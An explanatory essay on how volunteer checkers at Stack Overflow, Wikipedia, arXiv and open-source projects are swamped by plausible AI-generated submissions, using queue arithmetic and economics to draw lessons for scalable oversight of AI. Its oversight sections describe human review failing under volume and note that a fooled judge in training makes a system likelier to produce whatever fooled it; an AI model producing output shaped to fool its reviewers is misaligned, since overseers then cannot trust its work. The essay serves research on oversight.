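# How volunteer checking breaks when plausible work is cheap to produce, and what this means for human oversight of AI

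## How volunteer communities check work, and why AI oversight faces a similar task

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, people were using it to write answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The answers were very easy to make and looked good, but they were often wrong. The site's moderators complained in a notice that thousands of these answers had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure" (reproduced in Willison, 2022).

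Several large public projects, including Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and arXiv, depend on unpaid people to check what strangers submit. arXiv is an online archive where scientists post preprints, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Much open-source software, whose code anyone may read and offer to change, also depends on unpaid checkers. A checker is a person who decides whether submitted work is correct and acceptable, though communities use different names for the job, such as moderator, editor, reviewer or maintainer.

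Since 2022, a growing part of what checkers receive has been generated work, meaning text, code or reports that a language model produced wholly or mostly, whether good or bad. "Slop" is the communities' pejorative term for low-value generated work that someone submitted with little care. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content, which practitioners there often called "AI slop". Some people use the word more loosely, for anything made with any help from AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, is often advised to ignore the slop in this looser sense. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he takes the word to imply content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad, and declines to apply it to the AI-assisted reports curl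 now gets, because they are typically accurate.

### The ordinary path of a submission

An answer on Stack Overflow appears as soon as its author posts it, and all checking happens afterwards. Readers vote it up if they find it useful and down if they find it wrong or badly researched. According to the help page *Why Vote*, good content rises to the top of the page and incorrect content sinks. Votes also earn the author reputation, a rough measure of how much the community trusts them, and reputation brings powers. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) lists some of them: 15 points let a user flag a post, 500 let a user review posts from newcomers, and 2,000 let a user edit any question or answer. Elected moderators rank above these users, but the founders wanted to spread the work of moderation over "thousands of teeny-tiny slices of effort" by ordinary users.

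Under this arrangement, nobody has a duty to test a given answer. A vote reflects only what the voter happened to notice, and the site relies on many voters noticing different things. If they all miss an error, it harms the programmer who later copies the answer. In their notice, which the AI Incident Database quotes at more length, the moderators called the posting of ChatGPT answers "substantially harmful" both to the site and to people looking for correct answers. They also said that spotting a bad answer often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, which is more work than voting.

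Wikipedia also lets many new articles go live immediately, but the guidelines of its new pages patrol call for a patroller to review every new article unless its creator has earned an exemption. One version of those guidelines puts the number of patrollers at 1,668, including administrators and 809 editors with special permission to patrol. Search engines normally do not list a new page until a patroller has approved it, so the check happens after anyone with the link can read the article but before many people will come across it.

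The patroller looks for warnings from the site's software, goes through the page's history, reads the article and then looks at at least some of the sources it lists. The standard is deliberately low, and a page only has to be "not entirely unsuitable for inclusion". The patroller first checks for attack pages, copyright violations and vandalism. After those, the main test is notability, which roughly means whether reliable and independent sources have given the subject enough attention. A patroller can spend a long time on this test, and some editors have argued for spending less because the search for sources causes backlogs of submissions awaiting a decision.

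Removing an article takes longer than posting one. An administrator can delete the most obvious cases without discussion. In doubtful cases, a patroller can propose deletion and wait a week, during which any editor can stop the process by objecting. The patroller can instead open a discussion that runs for a week or more, after which an administrator carries out what the participants agreed. Before opening a discussion, the patroller is supposed to search for sources that might justify keeping the article, so the patroller does much of the work instead of the person who wrote it.

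In the second route, Articles for Creation, an experienced editor reviews a newer editor's draft before it becomes an article, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their tasks. Reviewers on either route can be too lenient or too harsh. A false article that passes will mislead readers, and may defame its subject if that is a living person. If a patroller treats a sound article harshly, Wikipedia may lose a new editor, which is why the guidelines ask patrollers to wait at least an hour before starting to remove a page that has no serious problem.

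arXiv checks papers before they appear, but the check is brief. Its page for *Volunteer Moderators* speaks of hundreds of subject experts who look at each day's submissions, and gives a typical day as 10 papers in about 10 minutes. That is a minute a paper. The moderator asks whether the paper sits in the right subject category and whether working researchers would plausibly take an interest in it. If the answer is yes, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes out. Moderators do not referee, and they give authors no feedback. Peer review, in which a journal sends a paper to specialists who examine its argument in detail, happens elsewhere if it happens at all.

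A minute was usually enough because a paper contains signs of who wrote it. An article from the research institute Data & Society describes the filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review. It says an experienced moderator could see at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods, and moderators let through most papers that showed this knowledge. The check therefore tests familiarity with a field, and it tests correctness only to the extent that the two go together. If moderators wrongly refuse a paper, the researcher loses time and perhaps priority. arXiv can mark a wrongly accepted paper as withdrawn, but the paper stays because arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent scholarly record.

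Contributors to open-source software submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes, reviews each request and either merges it into the code or declines it. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, describes the usual stages in *About pull requests*. The contributor copies the code, makes the change and opens the request. Automated tests run on it, reviewers comment line by line, and the contributor revises. The change is merged once the reviewers approve it and the tests pass. The proposal is public from the start, but users receive the change only after the review.

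According to Rahman and colleagues, a reviewer has to work out what a code change is for, judge its risks, ask for clarification, weigh the tests and decide whether the project can safely take the change on. They separate correctness from what they call reviewability. A correct change can be very hard to review if its author gives no reason for it or bundles too much together, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if its author explains it well.

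Much of this effort goes to people the maintainer doesn't know and may never deal with again. An earlier study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that casual contributors were 48.98% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects and wrote 1.73% of the commits, the individual recorded changes. If a maintainer merges a bad change, the project is left with the code and its users may encounter the bug. Declining a change can also discourage the contributor. Rahman and colleagues cite another study in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose requests had failed said the experience demotivated them or put them off contributing again.

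The slowest of the five checks is for vulnerability reports, in which someone tells a project that its software has a flaw an attacker could use. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled these reports as of September 2025. When a report arrived, only the reporter and a security team of seven experienced maintainers could see it. Someone replied within an hour on average, and then several team members spent hours to days investigating the claim, running the reporter's code and asking questions. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem, and some described ordinary bugs, which the team moved to the public bug tracker.

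For the small fraction of reports that held up, the team and the reporter agreed on how serious the flaw was and wrote a first fix together. The team then drafted a public advisory, gave the flaw a number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, warned the makers of operating systems about a week ahead, and published everything with the next release. Fully private handling is now the exception. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because the maintainers could no longer carry the load alone (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below the two higher severity grades. In its current policy, the curl team still promises to have a human acknowledge each report and to explain any rejection.

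Curl is already in use, with many billions of installations by Stenberg's count, so the team can only check a report after the flawed code has shipped. If the team dismisses a true report, users stay exposed. If it accepts a trivial one, it has to write an advisory, and everyone who ships or runs curl has to act on it.

Checkers do not always spend more time on decisions that are harder to undo. A vote takes seconds and later voters can outweigh it, but an arXiv moderator spends about a minute on a decision that is close to permanent. arXiv could work this way partly because its readers know that nobody has refereed the papers, and partly because few outsiders could write something that looked like a physics paper. Similar conditions held in the other communities. Rahman and colleagues describe an implicit social contract in code review, in which contributors make their changes reviewable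 and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Tools that write code make a change easier to produce without necessarily making it easier to review. Stenberg (2026) described the same problem as "Easy to generate, hard to process" on a slide about curl in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

### Scalable oversight

Companies that build AI systems need to check the systems' output both during and after training. Training relies partly on ratings from people, or from models standing in for people, and makes the better-rated kinds of output more likely. Scalable oversight is the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check unaided. The human judge is the person whose verdict such a method treats as the standard or uses as a training signal. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a claim and the judge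 assesses their arguments.

Researchers have defined the problem of overseeing AI in two ways, and the difference matters for any comparison with volunteers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote both definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on quantity, asking how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on difficulty, asking how to supervise systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Later work has mostly followed the second definition. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asks how to give accurate training supervision when a task is too complex for people to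 verify directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both problems, stating that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. They also cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who reports barely looking at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues have a reason to stress the problem, because they are arguing for a remedy, a kind of oral examination for the staff responsible. But the figures and admissions come from the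 laboratories, which have no obvious motive to exaggerate this weakness. This evidence does not establish how many errors get through as a result.

The experience of volunteer communities is useful here because Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and of no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Stack Overflow, Wikipedia, arXiv and the open-source projects have been dealing with large volumes of generated work, in some cases since 2022. They have done so largely in public, and some have kept counts. Volunteer checking and AI oversight both rely on a small supply of careful human judgement to check output that is plentiful and looks plausible. The question is what happened to checking in these communities once plausible work became easy to produce, which of their fixes kept working,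 and how much people designing AI oversight can rely on that experience.

The two settings also differ, which makes checking easier for a laboratory in some ways and harder in others. A volunteer community can turn away or penalise the strangers who submit work, but it has no say over the tools they use. A laboratory has the advantage that it can retrain the system, ask it for shorter or better-explained work, or run it less. It can also hire reviewers, while a volunteer community relies on people who are free to leave.

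In other respects, AI oversight is harder. If Stack Overflow's voters miss a wrong answer, the mistake is limited to that answer, but a wrong verdict used in training makes the system more likely to produce whatever fooled the judge. Also, nearly everything volunteers check is work that some available expert could judge correctly, given enough time. Oversight under the 2022 definition has to handle work that no available expert can judge, and the experience of moderators and maintainers is probably a weaker guide to that problem.

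## The arithmetic of a review queue: arrivals, checking time and the loss of the effort filter

Whether checkers can keep up depends on how many submissions arrive in a week (*a*), how many hours it takes to check one (*h*), and how many hours a week all the checkers together can give (*H*). The load is the work that arrives divided by the time there is to do it:

load = a × h / H

In a hypothetical software project, volunteers have 50 hours a week for review and a proper check takes 2 hours, so the project's review capacity is 25 submissions a week. If 20 arrive each week, the load is 20/25, or 0.8, and the volunteers keep up. If 40 arrive each week, the load is 1.6 and the backlog grows by 15 submissions a week. After ten weeks the backlog is 150 submissions, or six weeks of work.

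*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, defines each week's backlog as the previous backlog plus new work minus review capacity, with a minimum of zero. If new work exceeds capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit, and so does the wait for a decision. An extra weekend of reviewing shortens the queue once, but it then grows at the same rate as before.

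A load below 1 is sustainable but not necessarily comfortable. In the simplest standard queue, submissions arrive at random moments and checking times vary at random around their average. The average number of submissions in the system, including the one under review, is then load / (1 − load). For the invented project this gives:

| Arrivals per week | Load | Average number in the system | Average time to a decision |
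|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 4 | 1.4 days |
| 22.5 | 0.90 | 9 | 2.8 days |
| 23.75 | 0.95 | 19 | 5.6 days |
| 40 | 1.60 | grows by 15 a week | grows without limit |

Arrivals rise by less than a fifth between the first row and the third, but the time to a decision quadruples. This happens because submissions come in bunches, and checkers who had nothing to do in a quiet week can't save those hours for a busy one.

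Waiting also depends on how much checking times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard formula in which the average wait is the product of load / (1 − load), the average checking time, and (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of checking times divided by the square of their average. If every check takes exactly 2 hours, c² is 0 and the last factor is 0.5. If nine checks in ten take 1 hour and the tenth takes 11, the average is still 2 hours, but c² is 2.25 and the factor is 1.625, so the average wait is more than three times as long at the same load. A project that occasionally gets a submission needing days of investigation is therefore likely to have long waits even if most submissions are quick to check.

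### The cost of finding something useful

The load doesn't measure the quality of submissions, so we also need the valid share *v*, the fraction that turn out to be correct and useful. Checkers look at 1/v submissions on average to find a useful one, which takes h/v hours. At 2 hours per check, that is 12 hours when the valid share is 1 in 6 and 48 hours when it is 1 in 24. After such a drop, volunteers who spend their full 50 hours a week would find about one useful submission instead of four, even with no backlog. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar drop at curl, from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty.

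Checking submissions stops being worthwhile when too few of them are useful. Suppose a useful submission saves the invented project 24 hours of its own work, and checking any submission takes 2 hours. If a fraction v of submissions are useful, each check yields 24 × v hours of saved work on average. When 1 in 6 is useful, that is 4 hours, so checking is worthwhile. When 1 in 24 is useful, it is only 1 hour, and a checker who wants the best for the project should leave the submission unopened and write code instead. The break-even point is 1 in 12.

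The good submissions are lost along with the bad ones, and there may be more good ones than before. If arrivals rise from 20 to 160 a week while the valid share falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 24, the number of good submissions doubles, from about three a week to about seven. But finding each one now takes an average of 24 checks instead of six, so searching for them still isn't worth the reviewers' time.

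The calculation changes when missing a single item could be a disaster. If a true vulnerability report is worth 1,000 hours to a project, the security team should keep reading even when only 1 report in 24, or 1 in 400, is valid. The team can't rationally stop reading to protect its time, so it spends more hours per valid report as the valid share falls.

### The effort filter

Much of the screening used to happen before a checker saw anything, because producing a plausible submission took skill and time. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, gives this as the reason for building Vouch, a system that lets contributors take part only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the work of understanding a codebase and making a change "naturally filtered out many low quality contributions from unqualified people".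 GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how newcomers contributing through a mailing list had to subscribe, read for a while, learn the local habits, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered.

This filter was also imperfect. GitHub points out that it kept people out, and that well before language models, many projects deliberately lowered the barrier by using pull requests and labelling tasks suitable for beginners.

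Signalling theory explains why effort was informative. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) sets out the argument, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 for employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful but takes productive people less effort than unproductive ones. If employers pay more above a level of education that only productive people find worth reaching, only productive people will reach it, and employers will be right to treat education as a sign of productivity. This works only if the difference in effort between the two groups is large enough.

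Something similar held for code. Suppose a contributor would spend up to 10 hours to get a change accepted. Someone who knows the project needs 4 hours to write a plausible change, and someone who doesn't needs 15. Only the first person will submit one, so a maintainer who sees a plausible change can infer that its author knows the project. If a language model lets both people write one in a quarter of an hour, both will submit, and the maintainer can no longer make that inference. It fails because the second person's time has dropped below 10 hours. If the model had only cut the 4 hours to 1 and the 15 to 11, the second person still wouldn't have submitted a change.

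Unlike education in Spence's model, real effort also improved the work, since someone who spends days in a codebase learns how it fits together. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) treats AI as a substitute that produces the visible output of effort without building the skill. Contributors then understand less, and reviewers lose evidence of what they do understand. Reviewers also lose the information in honest mistakes. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to see from a patch what had confused a newcomer and which design decisions had been hard, but finds that language models now hide those gaps.

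The best measurement of a lost signal comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to time how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models spread, a proposal that fitted the job one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances as much as a $26 lower price. Better-fitted proposals had taken more time, and workers who took more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

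In the sample from after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and fit no longer predicted a good rating. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less time. Effort still predicted good ratings almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer see it in the text. To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

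*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the writing style of 2.1 million preprints with whether they were later published in a journal or at a conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no detected sign of a language model, but a lower chance among those with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. The study can't show cause, its detector was applied only to abstracts, and the data end in June 2024, so some good preprints had little time to get published. Still, an editor who used polished prose as a shortcut for judging quality before 2023 would be unwise to do so now.

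### Why careful contributors may leave

If submissions look alike, checkers have to treat them alike, which can drive out the better ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of this problem, a lemon being a bad used car. In one of its examples, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers can't judge a car's quality before buying it. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only owners whose cars are worth less than the going price *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. This is true at every price, so no one buys a car.

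In a review queue, checkers' attention plays the role of a buyer's money. If checkers give every plausible submission the attention that the average one deserves, a contributor who spent ten careful hours gets the same hurried look as someone who spent five minutes. Some careful contributors will then stop submitting, so the average quality of submissions falls and checkers give each one less attention. Akerlof counted the loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, and the equivalent here is the good work that people no longer submit.

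The analogy is imperfect because a maintainer, unlike Akerlof's car buyers, can find out a submission's quality before accepting it, by spending *h* hours on it. The argument therefore applies in full only to submissions that no one examines. Akerlof also assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but someone who forwards generated code without reading it may not know whether it is good. GitHub thinks most contributors mean well. This is compatible with the argument, because honest contributors who don't check their code lower the average quality just as dishonest ones do.

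### Contributors gain and reviewers pay

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) explains the problem with a different economic idea, the tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, each herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the gain, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. Contributors keep the credit for their submissions, while reviewers have to do the checking.

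This can happen without malice. Suppose, still using invented numbers, that a submission takes 6 minutes to generate and has a 1 in 24 chance of acceptance, which the contributor still values at 10 hours. The expected reward is 25 minutes, so the contributor gains 19 minutes on average. The project spends 2 hours for an expected benefit of 1 hour, so it loses an hour on average. If the submission had taken 4 hours to produce, an expected reward of 25 minutes would not have justified the work.

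Baltes and colleagues borrow a description of slop from *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), which says it typically looks competent on the surface, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. The low effort and ease of mass production increase arrivals, and the surface competence increases checking time because bad work is harder to dismiss at a glance.

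The commons account, unlike the lemons argument, covers a flood of good work. Baltes and colleagues note that accurate AI-assisted reports can also take up too much of a reviewer's time. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". As long as a person has to check some part of every submission, total checking time grows with the number of submissions, even if all of them are correct. The two accounts therefore suggest different remedies. Contributors need a new way to show care if the trouble is that good and bad submissions look alike, while the project has to limit how much people can submit if the trouble is overuse.

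The evidence for the commons account is mostly testimony. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), by the same researchers, analyses Reddit and Hacker News posts, but only from threads where developers explicitly used the phrase "AI slop". People who join such threads are likely to be annoyed already, so the posts are good evidence of how AI slop burdens reviewers but weak evidence of how common that burden is.

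### When checkers leave

Reviewers' hours come back every week unless the reviewers quit, whereas overgrazing can ruin a pasture for years. If reviewers quit, *H* falls and the load rises even if nothing else changes.

Suppose the 50 hours come from ten volunteers who give 5 hours each, and 24 submissions arrive a week. The load is 0.96, so the queue is long but stable. If one volunteer leaves, the remaining 45 hours cover only 22.5 submissions, and the backlog grows by 1.5 a week. If a second leaves, it grows by 4 a week. Each departure leaves the remaining volunteers with more work and a longer queue, which gives them more reason to leave.

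In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) gives a first-hand account of this pressure from reviewing for the open-source project Apache DataFusion. Lamb had always felt that anyone who took the trouble to open a pull request was owed a proper review. When the volume made that impossible, Lamb found it "deeply demotivating" and began to question the future of open-source software. Afroz and colleagues quote a message from a mentors' mailing list that mentions several Python groups taking a year off because of burnout. These individual accounts don't show how many checkers have left because of generated work.

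Long waits probably discourage careful contributors more than hasty ones, because someone who spent five minutes on a submission loses little if it sits unread for months. This would weaken any benefit from long waits reducing the number of submissions.

### Four kinds of failure

A community whose load exceeds 1 has to give something up. If it keeps its standards and accepts every submission into the queue, its backlog grows. This failure is the easiest to notice because anyone can count the waiting submissions.

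The invented project could clear its backlog by checking each submission less thoroughly. At 1 hour and 15 minutes per check, it could decide all 40 weekly submissions in its 50 hours. The queue would then look healthy while more errors got through. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response to congestion. In their model, a reviewer glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance is above some threshold. Time spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a busier queue raises the threshold. In one of their worked examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33% as risky items become more common. The reviewer would now pass an item with a 30% chance of error without examining it.

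Missed errors can also create more work later. If a fifth of the quickly checked submissions cause bugs that take 6 hours each to repair, the total work averages 2.45 hours per submission, more than the original 2. Lamb reports that more maintainers seem to be approving changes because a coding agent approved them, and that the code is worse as a result.

Checkers who are short of time can also wrongly reject good work by turning submissions down without assessing them. Whether a community drifts towards this or towards shallow checks depends largely on what happens to unexamined work by default. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that it is accepted, which is roughly how Stack Overflow treats a new answer. In a project that requires a maintainer's approval, unexamined work stays out, so a shortage of checking time makes the project lose good contributions instead of letting in bad ones. Rejected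 contributors may never learn that nobody read their work, and the project has no record of the good work it turned away.

Finally, a community can reduce arrivals by restricting who may submit. Ghostty has moved towards accepting contributions by invitation. This protects the checkers' time, but GitHub warns that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors who act in good faith. Outsiders can also be shut out without a formal rule. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to authors' reputations and institutions. Those may be poor substitutes. On Freelancer.com, what employers could see about a worker, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability. Afroz and colleagues add that future maintainers come from among newcomers, so a project that shuts newcomers out to save review time may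 later have fewer reviewers.

If submissions keep growing and checkers' hours don't, some combination of these failures is unavoidable. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that the backlog can then stay limited only if the share of submissions reviewed falls towards zero. If arrivals at the invented project started at 40 a week and doubled every year, it could properly check 63% of them in the first year, 31% in the second and 16% in the third.

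### What the model leaves out

The model describes a team with a queue, such as curl's security team, quite well. It fits Stack Overflow less well because answers there don't wait in a queue. *H* is also hard to estimate for volunteers, who may give more time in an emergency and less when they are bored. The value of *v* can also change, because models improve and can produce work worth having.

The biggest simplification is that every submission takes the same time to check. In practice, checkers sort submissions first, and a good first look can determine whether the backlog grows. Suppose 40 submissions arrive, 1 in 6 is good, and a six-minute look rejects 70% of the bad ones without losing any good ones. About 17 remain for a full check, and the whole job takes 37 hours instead of 80, well within the 50 available. If the bad ones look better and the same six minutes reject only 20% of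 them, the job takes about 71 hours and the backlog grows again. Arrivals, the valid share and the time for a full check are the same in both cases, and only the share of bad submissions that checkers can spot at a first look differs.

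## Judging by appearance: wrong answers that look right on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow relies mainly on readers' votes to sort good answers from bad. The person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted, to show later readers that it solved the problem. A former moderator interviewed for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) contrasted the site with forums where you have to read a hundred posts. On Stack Overflow, the moderator said, "it's always the top one or two that answer your question".

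Most people who judge answers on Stack Overflow don't know the right answer themselves. The asker didn't, and many voters came with the same question. They can try a solution and see whether it seems to work, but otherwise they go by how well the answer is written. That was reasonable when people who didn't understand a subject usually wrote about it badly. A language model writes well even about subjects it gets wrong, so if its wrong answer also seems to work, only an expert reading closely will find the error.

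Mistaken votes also affect later decisions because they earn the answerer reputation. According to Wu and colleagues, many newcomers posted generated answers with little checking to gain points quickly. In principle, someone whose wrong answers are convincing could collect enough votes to gain power over other people's correct answers.

### The ban of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Stack Overflow's moderators banned its answers within days. Thousands of plausible but often wrong answers had overwhelmed the site's volunteers. The moderators wrote in their notice, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, that many people were trying out ChatGPT "without the expertise or willingness to verify" its answers. More answers were arriving, each took longer to check, and fewer were good.

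The moderators said the ban was temporary and meant to reduce the volume of ChatGPT posts. Anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the notice would face sanctions, even if the post would otherwise have been acceptable. For a time, the company that runs the site let moderators go straight to a 30-day suspension.

The clause about acceptable posts let moderators remove an answer by showing that a model had written it, without having to show that it was wrong. A moderator could then remove fifty answers from one account without testing the code in each. This meant removing correct generated answers too, which was sensible if most generated answers were bad and moderators could tell which answers were generated. The first condition held fairly well in early 2023, but disagreement over the second led to a strike.

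### How often readers miss errors

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) chose 517 Stack Overflow questions of different types, ages and popularity and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the answer the asker had accepted and against documentation and tutorials. They found errors in 52% of the answers. The rate was 47% for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones, which are the kind a live site receives.

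The labelling took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer, though this included judging whether answers were complete and concise. Few of the errors were easy to see. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports as soon as someone tries to run the code. Logic errors made up 48%, and in 39% the code misused a library or function, or called one that didn't exist. Other answers solved the wrong problem. One person asked why the file upload option on a web page wasn't showing. ChatGPT discussed file paths and how to find a file on the computer, but the page only needed a suitable label on one element.

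Kabir and colleagues used accepted human answers as their standard, so they have no error rate for ordinary human answers. The 52% figure shows that generated answers were often wrong, but not how much worse they were than the answers people usually posted.

The researchers then tested whether readers would notice the errors. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared a ChatGPT answer with a human one for each of up to eight questions. The two answers had the same formatting and appeared in random order. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could run the code and search the web, but they couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly two minutes per answer.

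The twelve participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but participants who knew a topic better did not do significantly better on it. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help.

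The percentages are rough for the same reason. Still, these readers had been asked to look for errors, and had tools for finding them and a second answer to compare, which is more than most voters have. Adding more voters may not help much, because the same polished explanation can persuade all of them. If five readers each missed an error 39% of the time, all five would miss it less than 1% of the time, but only if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely. And even if one of the five spots the error, one downvote doesn't outweigh four upvotes.

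Participants were better at telling which answer came from ChatGPT, and got this right 81% of the time. They went by tone, length, tidy structure and odd mistakes. That result supports the moderators' decision to ask about origin instead of correctness, but participants had an easier task than moderators do. They knew that exactly one of the two answers was ChatGPT's, so guessing would have been right half the time, whereas a moderator sees a single answer that may or may not be generated.

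The error rate is out of date, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and current models answer questions like these far more reliably. The 39% reflects how readers judge answers, and it won't necessarily fall as models improve. A reader who has found the last fifty generated answers correct has less reason to test the next one, and the remaining errors may be subtler. People who rate answers for AI training face much the same difficulty.

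Recognising generated answers by who posted them has also become less promising. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks words typical of language models across the network that includes Stack Overflow. Among 9,573 regular authors, who had posted at least three answers in both the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, use of these words also rose more on sites with more code. This effect was about 60% as large as the one across all authors, though it was statistically significant on only one measure. Part of the rise therefore came from established contributors, whom readers had reason to trust, but some of them may only have polished their own answers with a model. The data also leave out deleted answers, so they miss much of what moderators caught.

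### The dispute over detectors

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange, the company behind the network of the same name, privately told moderators to stop using detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Stack Exchange (2023) later published the instruction in full. The company had run detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, so any post they flagged was a false alarm. The detectors flagged 32% of these posts, give or take 6 percentage points. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced this to 12%, give or take 7 percentage points.

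The company also cited research in which detectors misclassified 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. On its own sites, users in Pakistan had received 3.6 times as many suspensions for generated answers as their share of participation would suggest, users in India 1.75 times, and users in the United States 0.6 times. The company took this as a sign of bias in the tools.

A false-alarm rate that looks modest can still do a lot of damage, because most people who post are honest. Suppose newcomers post 1,000 answers, 100 written by a model and 900 by people. A detector catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the 900, which is 45. Of the 125 flagged answers, 36% were written by people. At the 12% false-alarm rate the company measured when detectors agreed, 108 answers written by people are flagged along with the 80 generated ones, so 57% of the accused authors did nothing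 wrong.

The result depends on how common generated answers are. If a model wrote only 20 of the 1,000 answers, the detector with the 5% rate would catch 16 and wrongly flag 49, so three quarters of the flagged answers would be genuine. The company seems at one point to have confused this share with the share of genuine posts that get flagged. It estimated that around half of genuine posts would trigger at least one of two detectors, and then wrote that half of the flagged posts could be false positives, which doesn't follow.

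Newcomers are especially exposed to such mistakes. A moderator can compare a regular contributor's suspicious answer with years of earlier posts, but a newcomer has no such record and may leave after a suspension. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, gave this as a reason for acting. He linked the detectors to a "dramatic upswing" in suspensions of users who had posted little or nothing before, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023).

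The moderators replied that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions. If a moderator runs the detector only on answers that already look suspicious, and half of those are generated, then out of 100 such answers it catches 40 of the 50 generated ones and wrongly flags two or three of the 50 honest ones. About 6% of the flagged answers are then honest, instead of 36%. The company could therefore be right about the detectors even if the moderators were right about their suspensions. But this calculation holds only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the moderator's. Both may wrongly flag the same stiff, formal English, and the company argued that users had learned from faulty detectors what generated text sounds like.

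The company's test could not settle this, because it measured how well detectors performed on old posts, not how often moderators had wrongly suspended someone. The figures by country also have another possible explanation. A commenter on the published instruction at Stack Exchange pointed out that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more.

The new rule placed nearly the whole burden of proof on the moderators. They could act only if an author freely admitted using ChatGPT or left obvious traces in the text, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff. The company ruled out hunches, writing style and the timing of posts as grounds for suspension. In its public version of the policy, Stack Exchange acknowledged that most suspensions issued so far would not have met this standard.

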